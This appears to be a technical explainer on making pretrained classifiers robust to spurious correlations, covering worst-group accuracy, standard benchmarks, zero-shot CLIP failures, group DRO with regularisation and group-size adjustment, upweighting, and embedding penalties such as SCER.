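# Making pretrained models robust by fine-tuning: group DRO, invariant risk minimisation, reweighting and contrastive training, and the labels they need

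## What goes wrong in a pretrained model, and how is it measured?

A pretrained model is a machine-learning model trained once on a large, general dataset and then used by other people for many tasks. Such a model can score well on average and still fail on some kinds of input, often those where a misleading cue, such as the background of a photograph, points to the wrong answer. Researchers have proposed several ways to fix this after pretraining. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains the model to do well on whichever kind of input it currently handles worst. Invariant risk minimisation trains it to rely on features whose relation to the answer stays the same across different parts of the data. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the examples that a first model got wrong, and contrastive fine-tuning pulls together the model's internal representations of examples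 that share an answer. All of these methods need labelled examples and further training, which is a drawback because much of the appeal of recent pretrained models is that they can classify without either.

### Embeddings and zero-shot classification

A pretrained network turns each input into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the image or text. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights until these vectors capture features useful for tasks the developers did not anticipate.

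Research on robustness uses two sorts of pretrained model. The first sort needs further training before it can take on a new classification task. It includes ResNet-50, an image network that researchers usually pretrain on the labelled photographs of the ImageNet dataset, and BERT, a language model. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) and *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) use these two models. The second sort, which includes OpenAI's CLIP, can classify without further training. Results for one sort do not automatically hold for the other.

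CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Its developers trained the pair on a huge collection of images with their captions, so that the embedding of an image ends up most similar to the embedding of its own caption. This puts images and texts in one shared space, and zero-shot classification exploits that. The user writes each class name into a short sentence, or prompt, such as "This is a picture of a landbird", and passes it through the text encoder, which gives one text embedding $v_c$ for each class $c$. The image encoder gives an embedding $u$ for the image. The image then gets the class whose text embedding is most similar to its own, by cosine similarity:

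$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \; \frac{u^\top v_c}{\|u\|\,\|v_c\|}$$

To get probabilities, one divides the similarities by a constant called the temperature and applies the softmax function, which rescales them to sum to one. The temperature changes how confident the probabilities look but never which class comes first. The rule uses no training examples from the task, but it does depend on the wording of the prompt, which affects the scores below.

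### Spurious attributes and groups

Fine-tuning means further training of some or all of a pretrained model's weights on data for a task. (Cheaper variants leave the model frozen and train only a linear classifier, called a linear probe, or a small network, called an adapter, on its embeddings.) The ordinary way to fine-tune is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Given $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct class $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ that grows as the model's answer gets worse, ERM picks the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss:

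$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

The training objective does not constrain how the model reaches its answers. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, separate the cues that a classifier might use into robust and spurious ones. When the task is to recognise cars, the body of the car is a robust cue, while a highway in the background is spurious because it goes with cars in the dataset but is not what makes something a car. If highways and cars coincide often enough, a model that relies on the highway can do well on held-out images from the same source, but it fails on a car in a field.

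A feature of this kind, which goes with the class in the training data but does not define it, is a spurious attribute. Researchers make its effect visible by sorting the examples into groups, usually one for each combination of class and attribute. Two kinds of bird on two kinds of background give four groups. Write $P$ for the distribution of all examples and $P_g$ for the distribution of those in group $g$. The average error and the worst-group error of a classifier $f$ are then

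$$L_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

$$L_{\text{wg}}(f) = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

For evaluation, $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so each error is one minus an accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group, and the robustness gap is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy.

The two errors can differ because the average weights each group by its size. If every example belongs to exactly one group, and group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the data and has error $L_g$, then the average error is $L_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g p_g L_g$. A group that makes up 1% of the data can therefore lower average accuracy by at most one percentage point, even if the model gets every example in it wrong.

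Worst-group accuracy is safer to read first than the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, because a model that does badly on every group has a small gap. On a benchmark of satellite images, for example, zero-shot CLIP has a gap of only 2.7 points, but its accuracy is just 13.2% on average and 10.5% on the worst group.

### The four standard benchmarks

Most experiments on robust fine-tuning use some or all of the same four datasets. The figures for the first three come from Sagawa and colleagues, who set up these versions of the tasks.

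| Benchmark | Task | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) |
| CelebA | blond or not blond | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) |
| MultiNLI | does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither | negation words | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with negation) |
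| CivilComments | toxic or non-toxic comment | mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | groups overlap |

Sagawa and colleagues made the artificial Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water (oceans and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so a classifier that looked only at the background would be 95% accurate on such data but would get every waterbird on land wrong. The validation set is held out for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. In both this set and the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds because the rare groups would otherwise have had too few test images to measure. To report average accuracy, they weight the groups by their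 training proportions. They also warn that tuning would probably be harder and noisier than on Waterbirds for a practitioner who simply set aside part of a skewed dataset for validation.

Fine-tuned models also rely on the background, though less than the background-only classifier does. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM, it correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land and 96.3% of waterbirds on water, but only 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. The ERM model that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence had the same average accuracy, 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0% rather than 72.6%. Liu and colleagues chose their settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which probably explains much of the difference.

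CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces, each labelled with a list of attributes. The task here is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender, recorded as male or female. The training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, so a model can do well on average by treating signs of being male as evidence against blond hair.

MultiNLI is a test of language understanding. Each example has two sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers produced the data, and their contradictions contain the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" unusually often. The spurious attribute is whether any of these words is present, so the three classes and two attribute values give six groups. The official test set is accessible only through an online leaderboard, which does not show accuracy by group.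 Sagawa and colleagues therefore pooled the public data and split it again, with half for training, a fifth for validation and the rest for testing.

CivilComments consists of comments on online articles. The usual version comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for models used on data that differs from their training data. It has a training set, 45,180 validation comments and 133,782 test comments. At least ten crowdworkers judged whether each comment was toxic, and crowdworkers also marked whether it mentioned any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Pairing each identity with each class, toxic or non-toxic, gives 16 groups. The groups overlap, since a comment about Muslim women counts under two identities, and a comment that mentions no identity belongs to none of them. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026)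 still uses these 16 groups and scores its classifiers by their lowest accuracy on any of them.

A low worst-group score on CivilComments can mean that a classifier misses abuse, as easily as that it raises false alarms. The benchmark was motivated by concern about false alarms, where classifiers flag harmless comments merely because they mention, say, Muslims or gay people. But for the BERT model that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned with ERM, the worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians. The model caught 57.4% of these, while it correctly classified 96.3% of the non-toxic comments that mention Christians.

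### The fault before any fine-tuning

So far, the problem has come from the task's training data, which pairs the class with a misleading cue. A zero-shot classifier is not trained on that data, so it might avoid the problem. CLIP's developers had found that CLIP held up better than models trained on ImageNet when the images came from a new source. In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) tested whether this was also true of groups within a single dataset. They evaluated eleven pretrained models, nine for images and two for text, on nine benchmarks. The table gives their results for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

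| Benchmark | What separates the groups in a class | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 92.2 | 36.6 | 55.6 |
| CelebA | gender | 81.9 | 74.0 | 7.9 |
| Living-17 | finer category | 86.7 | 6.0 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | source dataset | 69.9 | 39.1 | 30.8 |

Living-17 sorts ImageNet photographs of living things into broad classes that each contain several finer categories. The class "ape", for example, includes gibbons and gorillas. CIFAR-10.02 merges two collections of small images that have the same ten classes but come from different sources. In both benchmarks, the groups are different varieties of the same class, and there is no spurious attribute such as a background or a negation word. CLIP can place one variety near the class name and another near the name of a different class.

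The Living-17 result is the most striking, with 86.7% accuracy on average and 6.0% on the worst group. (The paper's introduction attributes the 6.0% to CelebA, but the detailed results clearly show it belongs to Living-17.) The worst-group figure probably rests on few images. ImageNet has 50 validation images per category, so if the worst group is one such category, 6.0% means three right answers out of fifty. The model almost certainly fails on this group, but the exact figure could easily be a few points higher or lower.

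A bigger image encoder does not reliably improve worst-group accuracy. With CLIP's larger ViT-L/14 encoder, it rises from 39.1% to 72.0% on CIFAR-10.02, but falls to 25.7% on Waterbirds and 4.0% on Living-17. The problem also occurs in text. GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, has an average zero-shot accuracy of 74.8% on CivilComments but only 16.0% on the worst group.

CelebA is the exception in the table. Zero-shot CLIP has much lower average accuracy there than the ResNet-50 that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned with ERM (81.9% against 95.6%), but much higher worst-group accuracy (74.0% against 47.2%). The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it fits the idea that pretraining and fine-tuning each introduce their own biases, and that a model can be free of the task data's bias and still have many others.

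The Waterbirds figure is less certain than it appears in the table. A second set of results in the same paper, also for zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-50, gives 49.8% on the worst group and 91.0% on average. Different prompts could explain the discrepancy. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is large in both cases, at 56 points in the table and 41 here, but the number of points a repair method adds over zero-shot CLIP depends on which result is used as the baseline.

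For each benchmark, Zhang and Ré tried several prompt templates and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Their zero-shot scores are therefore somewhat inflated, since a user who couldn't compare templates might well have chosen a worse one. Choosing a template this way also requires validation examples with known classes and groups, so the procedure needs labels even though the classifier isn't trained.

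### Three kinds of labels

"Needs no labels" can mean several things in this field, and a good deal of the argument over robust fine-tuning turns on which.

Class labels on the training data give the correct answer for each example, such as waterbird, blond or toxic. Any training that fits a model to correct answers, including ERM, needs them.

Group labels on the training data record which group each example belongs to. Some methods need only environment labels, which record the conditions under which each part of the data was collected. An environment might be one hospital or one camera, and the strength of the spurious correlation differs between environments.

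Researchers use group labels on the validation data to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training. These labels are easy to overlook because no gradients are computed from them. Liu and colleagues distinguish them from group labels on the training data. A method that its designers describe as working "without group labels" often omits them only from training and still uses them for validation.

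The work needed to get group labels depends heavily on the dataset. Waterbirds needs no extra labelling, because the people who made the images chose each background. On MultiNLI, a search for four negation words supplies the labels. CivilComments is closer to ordinary practice, since somebody has to read each comment and mark every identity it mentions, for 269,038 comments in the training set or 45,180 in the validation set. In all three cases, somebody must first suspect that the background, the negation words or the identities matter before anyone can label them.

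Measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels on the test data too. Every score in this literature depends on them, even for methods that use no group labels at any earlier stage.

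## How does group distributionally robust optimisation work?

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, which is the most direct way to raise worst-group accuracy when the training examples have group labels. Earlier researchers had used it where the mix of classes or data sources might change. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large pretrained networks, using a ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT for MultiNLI. They found that it often doesn't help such networks unless something also keeps them from fitting the training data perfectly.

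### From the worst distribution to the worst group

Distributionally robust optimisation in general is a way to prepare a model for data that differ from its training data. One chooses a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that the model might meet, then looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest expected loss on the worst of them. If $L_Q(\theta)$ is the expected loss on a distribution $Q$, the objective is

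$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; L_Q(\theta)$$

The result depends heavily on the choice of $\mathcal{Q}$. A common choice is every distribution within some distance of the training distribution, but a large set of this kind includes many implausible distributions, and guarding against them all makes the model too pessimistic. Sagawa and colleagues instead use what they know about the spurious attribute. They treat the training data as a mixture of $m$ groups, and $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every possible mixture of those groups:

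$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \; : \; q_g \ge 0, \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

For Waterbirds, this covers any mix of the four combinations of bird and background, including one with only waterbirds on land.

Now write $L_g(\theta)$ for the expected loss on group $g$. On a mixture with proportions $q$, the expected loss is $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, which is a weighted average of the group losses. A weighted average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, and it equals that number when all the weight is there. Therefore

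$$\sup_{q} \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta) \; = \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

and a search over infinitely many distributions comes down to comparing $m$ numbers. In practice one only has a sample from each group, so group DRO uses the average loss over the $n_g$ training examples in each:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \,\in\, g} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

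The model needs no group labels after training, since it classifies from the input alone. The objective only covers changes in group proportions. If the photographs of waterbirds on land themselves change, for example because they come from a different camera, the new data lie outside $\mathcal{Q}$. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also treats group DRO as ordinary DRO with a particular choice of $\mathcal{Q}$, and proposes a hierarchical set instead.

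### The training algorithm

The obvious way to minimise a maximum is to find the worst group at each step and train on that group. An earlier algorithm for group DRO did roughly this, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group, starting from equal weights, and shifts these gradually. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a group $g$ at random, with the same chance for each group, then draw an example from it and compute the loss $\ell$.
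2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Take a gradient step on the model, scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \, q_g \nabla \ell$.

Steps 2 and 3 are called an exponentiated-gradient step. With a batch that contains several groups, one can update all the weights at once from each group's average loss $\hat{L}_g$ in the batch:

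$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp(\eta_q \hat{L}_g)}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'} \exp(\eta_q \hat{L}_{g'})}$$

Suppose there are two groups with weights of 0.5 each, losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and a step size of 0.5. The multipliers are $e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$ and $e^{0.6} \approx 1.822$. Multiplying each weight by its multiplier and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives new weights of about 0.378 and 0.622, so the second group's loss has about 1.65 times the weight of the first's in the next gradient step. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would reach 0.731 after two updates and 0.924 after five. Typical step sizes are much smaller. With a step size of 0.01, the first update would move the weights only to 0.4975 and 0.5025.

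The losses change as the model trains more and more on the second group. The weights stop changing when the two losses are equal, but one group's weight may still be much larger than the other's. A group that is hard to fit can keep a large weight for the rest of training, however many examples it has.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that this procedure converges for convex losses. With the model's weights averaged over $T$ iterations, the expected gap between the worst-group loss and its minimum shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the gap takes four times as many iterations. Their bound on the gap also grows slightly faster than the number of groups. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so for them the evidence is experimental.

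Group DRO adds a modest amount of computation. Sagawa and colleagues report a running time within 5% of ordinary training for the same number of epochs, or passes through the data. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger difference, with group DRO taking 0.0915 seconds per iteration and ERM taking 0.0654. The two papers' implementations probably differ.

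### Why it fails on a network that fits its training data

A large network can fit every training example, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its loss is then close to zero in every group, and so is the maximum over groups. A network that ERM has trained to this point is therefore also close to optimal for group DRO. Continuing to train it with group DRO would barely change the group weights or the network, because a loss close to zero multiplies a group's weight by roughly $e^0 = 1$ and the gradients nearly vanish.

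Such a network can still fail on new images. It may have memorised the few waterbirds on land individually while relying on the background for everything else. The group DRO objective does not address this failure to generalise from training to test data, because it only involves training data.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning each network with different kinds of regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in per cent.

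| Benchmark | Regularisation | ERM, training | Group DRO, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | standard | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | strong penalty | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
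| CelebA | early stopping | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | standard | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, all the models fit even their worst group almost perfectly. Group DRO has the same worst-group test accuracy as ERM on CelebA and is only 0.7 points better on MultiNLI.

Waterbirds doesn't fit this pattern. Sagawa and colleagues summarise the standard-training results as showing no improvement in worst-group test accuracy, but on Waterbirds group DRO raised it from 60.0% to 76.9%. Sampling error in the test set can't explain a 17-point difference, since they put the standard deviation for a similar ERM model at 1.9 points, though that figure leaves out variation between training runs. A plausible explanation is that many different parameter settings fit the 4,795 training images perfectly, and that group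 DRO may reach a better one because it weights the groups differently while the losses are still falling. This is compatible with the zero-loss argument, which shows that these solutions have equal objective values but not which one a particular algorithm will find.

### How regularisation rescues it

The strong penalty in the table is an $\ell_2$ penalty, which discourages large weights by adding $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the loss. The usual coefficient for a ResNet-50 is $\lambda = 0.0001$, but Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 0.1 for CelebA and 1.0 for Waterbirds. For early stopping, they trained the image models for one epoch, instead of 50 on CelebA and 300 on Waterbirds, and BERT for 3 epochs instead of 20.

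A network under these restrictions can no longer fit every training example, and the objective affects which ones it gets wrong. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so misclassifying them adds little to the average loss that ERM minimises. With the strong penalty, ERM's worst-group training accuracy falls to 35.7%, and its test accuracy falls too. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group instead, and its worst-group training accuracy stays at 97.5%. Regularisation also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of this accuracy carries over to new images.

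Regularisation alone lowers ERM's worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3% or 6.7%, so some of the comparisons in the table overstate group DRO's advantage. With a strong penalty on CelebA, group DRO scores 86.7% and ERM 37.8%, but nobody who cared about the worst group would train an ERM model that way. When Sagawa and colleagues gave each method the best settings they could find, group DRO reached 88.9% on CelebA and ERM 47.8%, which is still a gap of 41 points.

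In most of these experiments, group DRO's average accuracy is only slightly lower than ERM's. With the strong penalty on CelebA, average accuracy is 93.5% for group DRO and 95.8% for ERM. With early stopping on MultiNLI, it is 81.4% for group DRO and 82.8% for ERM.

The right kind of regularisation depends on the model. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven strengths of $\ell_2$ penalty on BERT, from 0.01 to 10, and none did better than no penalty, so they had to rely on early stopping for MultiNLI. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, also found group DRO sensitive to regularisation on Waterbirds. After about 100 epochs, worst-group accuracy on their validation set became unstable, while training accuracy stayed close to 100%. Users therefore have to search for the penalty and the stopping point, which requires group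 labels on the validation data as well as the training data.

### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalise worse than large ones. In the Waterbirds model, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, while for the largest group the drop was 1.0 point. Equal training losses would thus leave the smallest group worse off on new images. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding an estimate of the gap to each group's loss:

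$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{adj}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \Big\{ \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \,\in\, g} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big\}$$

The form $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ comes from standard results on how generalisation depends on sample size, and $C$ is a constant to tune. On Waterbirds the best value was $C = 2$. This adds about 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss of the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the two adjusted losses are equal only when the training loss on the smaller group is about 0.23 lower. The added term affects group DRO by changing which group counts as the worst. It would make no difference under ERM, because it doesn't depend on $\theta$ and would only shift the total loss by a constant.

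Worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, though average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gap between training and test varied less across groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Too large a constant overcorrects, as with $C = 4$, where waterbirds on land did better at the expense of landbirds on land.

### Would fixed weights do as well?

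A simpler approach, upweighting, gives each example a fixed weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, which is equivalent to sampling all the groups equally often. On Waterbirds, each waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. Upweighting needs the same group labels as group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with ERM and group DRO, tuning the penalty and the stopping point for each. The figures are worst-group test accuracies in per cent.

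| Benchmark | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Upweighting provides most of the gain on the two image benchmarks but none on MultiNLI, where it scores slightly below ERM (by about one standard deviation) and 13 points below group DRO. Some groups are harder to fit than others for reasons unrelated to their size, and fixed weights can't adjust for this. Sagawa and colleagues attribute the MultiNLI result to overemphasis on the rare group.

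A better set of fixed weights might have matched group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses and under mild conditions, the group DRO solution also minimises the average loss under some fixed weighting of the data. For non-convex losses, they show with a two-point example that such a weighting may not exist.

The example has two data points, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a model with a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Three values of $\theta$ matter: one that suits $z_1$, one that suits $z_2$, and a compromise with a loss of 0.6 on both. The losses below are one set that fits this description. The last column is the average loss when $z_1$ has weight $w$ and $z_2$ has weight $1-w$.

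| Parameter | Loss on $z_1$ | Loss on $z_2$ | Worst loss | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | $1-w$ |
| $\theta_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | $w$ |
| $\theta^*$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Group DRO selects $\theta^*$ because its worst loss is lowest. For any $w$, the smaller of $w$ and $1-w$ is at most 0.5, so either $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$ has a lower weighted average loss than $\theta^*$, whose average is 0.6. Training with fixed weights therefore ends at a solution that fails completely on one of the points. This can't happen with convex losses. If $\theta^*$ lies between the other two values, a convex loss on $z_1$ would have to stay on or below the straight line from 0 to 1, and a convex loss on $z_2$ on or below the line from 1 to 0. These lines cross at 0.5, so the losses couldn't both be 0.6.

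The example concerns the two objectives, not the algorithms used in practice to minimise them. When the loss is non-convex, the group DRO algorithm is not guaranteed to find $\theta^*$. Fixed weights also have a practical drawback, because even where the right ones exist, finding them amounts to solving the group DRO problem first.

Later comparisons suggest that group DRO has a smaller advantage over simple rebalancing. Park and colleagues report figures from a large 2023 benchmark study by Yang and colleagues, including results for a resampling method that uses group labels. Group DRO has higher worst-group accuracy than resampling on Waterbirds (78.6% against 77.7%), CelebA (89.0% against 87.4%) and MultiNLI (76.0% against 72.3%), but lower on CivilComments (70.6% against 73.3%). Changing the weights during training therefore seems to help most on MultiNLI, and elsewhere most of the benefit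 may come from having group labels.

### What if the groups are wrong or incomplete?

Group DRO requires a group label on every training example. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lists this requirement and the resources needed for retraining as the method's main drawbacks. One response is to guess the groups and then run group DRO on the guesses. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes two such methods, SSA and GIC. Just Train Twice uses a related strategy based on a first model's errors. How well these methods work depends on how much group DRO's performance drops when the groups are inaccurate.

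Sagawa and colleagues ran one test of this on CelebA. They withheld the gender labels and instead supplied a related attribute, whether the person is wearing lipstick. They also added four attributes intended as distractions: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Five yes-or-no attributes and two hair colours make 64 groups. The resulting model's worst-group accuracy on the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the true gender labels and 37.8% for ERM. All three models were trained with a strong penalty.

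The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Wearing lipstick correlates closely with gender in photographs of celebrities, and the experimenters chose it because they already knew which attribute mattered. CelebA is also large enough that 64 groups have about 2,500 images each on average. Dividing Waterbirds into as many groups would leave about 75 images in each, and the rarest combinations would have far fewer or none.

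Park and colleagues tested group DRO under harder conditions on ColorMNIST, a two-class task with handwritten digits in red or green, where colour correlates with class in training. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits, so even a classifier that used only shape could score only about 75%. The first test strengthened the correlation between colour and class, which shrank the smallest group.

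| Strength of the correlation | Smallest training group | ERM, worst group (%) | Group DRO, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3,002 | 30.9 | 73.1 |
| 90% | 1,469 | 7.8 | 72.7 |
| 95% | 731 | 10.1 | 70.7 |
| 99% | 138 | 8.5 | 38.7 |

Group DRO's accuracy stays close to the ceiling until the smallest group has only 138 examples, when it falls by almost half. When Park and colleagues removed one group from the training data, group DRO scored 44.1% on the worst group and ERM scored 9.7%. The remaining groups evidently carry some of the information, since 3,000 digits of the other class still had a colour that went against the correlation.

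In another test, a separate algorithm guessed the groups. When its guesses agreed with the true groups more than 95% of the time, group DRO had an average test accuracy of 68.2%. At about 70% agreement, accuracy fell to 54.6%, barely better than random guessing on a two-class task. Replacing one attribute with a closely related one is apparently much less harmful than getting many individual labels wrong.

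### Adding a penalty on the embeddings

Group DRO acts on the losses of the groups and does not constrain the embeddings. When Park and colleagues plotted the embeddings of a Waterbirds model trained with group DRO, images of the same kind of bird were still separated by background, though less than under ERM. Such plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so they are only suggestive, but they motivate a line of work from 2025 that adds a penalty on the embeddings to the group DRO loss.

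Park and colleagues call their version SCER. It starts from the mean embedding of each group. The difference between the means for waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land shows how the embedding moves when only the background changes. Averaging such differences over the classes gives a spurious direction, $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$. A core direction, $\Delta_{\text{core}}$, comes from changing the bird and keeping the background. Let $\beta$ be the weights of the final linear layer and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the embeddings. For a two-class task with one weight vector, two numbers describe how much the classifier depends on each direction:

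$$s = \frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma \beta}}, \qquad c = \frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{\text{core}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma \beta}}$$

Here $s$ is how far, in standard deviations, the classifier's score moves when the background changes, and $c$ is how far it moves when the bird changes. Training minimises the group DRO loss plus $\lambda_{\text{spur}}\, s - \lambda_{\text{core}}\, c$, which pushes $s$ down and $c$ up. The method needs group labels on all the training data to compute both the group DRO loss and the means.

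A theorem supports the choice of penalty. If the embeddings in each group follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, and two of the four groups are almost absent from training, then the worst-group error of an ERM classifier is usually

$$\Phi\Big(\frac{s - c}{2}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $c = 3$ and $s = 1$, the error is about 16%, and eliminating the dependence on the background ($s = 0$) would lower it to about 7%. The assumptions are strong, though. The penalty also departs from the theorem, because Park and colleagues define it with the absolute values of the differences between means, where the theorem uses the signed differences. It is better to read the theorem as a motivation than as a guarantee.

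ElRep, which Wen and colleagues proposed in the same year, uses a simpler penalty on two norms of the matrix of final-layer embeddings. The penalty does not use groups, but Park and colleagues list ElRep among the methods that use group labels because it is used together with group DRO.

In Park and colleagues' comparisons, SCER has the highest worst-group accuracy on all six benchmarks (four of images and two of text), except for a tie with ElRep on CelebA at 91.4%. It is harder to tell how much SCER adds to group DRO, because published figures for group DRO vary widely. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes another method for spurious correlations, provides a further set of these figures. The last two rows give SCER's results under Park and colleagues' two experimental set-ups.

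| Method and source of the figures | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | MultiNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |
| Group DRO with early stopping, Izmailov and colleagues in 2022 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 73.5 |
| Group DRO, Yang and colleagues in 2023 | 78.6 | 89.0 | 76.0 |
| Group DRO, *SAGE* | 89.9 | 88.9 | – |
| SCER, set-up of Izmailov and colleagues | 91.7 | 91.9 | 77.9 |
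| SCER, set-up of Yang and colleagues | 91.2 | 91.4 | 76.8 |

On Waterbirds, SCER beats group DRO by almost 13 points using Yang and colleagues' figure for group DRO, but the two are about level using Sagawa and colleagues' figure. On MultiNLI, Park and colleagues emphasise a gain of 4.4 points over early-stopped group DRO, but the original 2019 group DRO result was only 0.2 points below theirs. The gain on CelebA is more consistent, at one to three points. Comparing across papers is risky because tuning and stopping rules differ, but a new method that beats a weak run of group DRO may not beat a stronger one.

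The stronger evidence for the embedding penalty comes from the difficult versions of ColorMNIST, where Park and colleagues ran both methods themselves and found large differences, though the dataset is artificial. At a correlation of 99%, SCER's worst-group accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 38.7% for group DRO. With one group missing, the figures were 59.6% and 44.1%. When the groups were guessed unreliably, SCER's average accuracy was 65.1%, compared with 54.6% for group DRO.

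### Group DRO in recent comparisons

Group DRO is still a standard baseline in 2026. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses it as its only baseline with full group supervision, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* also includes it. However, it no longer has the best scores everywhere. *SAGE* reports that deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on a small balanced set, reaches 92.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 89.9% for group DRO. On CelebA, group DRO reaches 88.9% and deep feature reweighting 88.3%, a difference well within the spread between runs.

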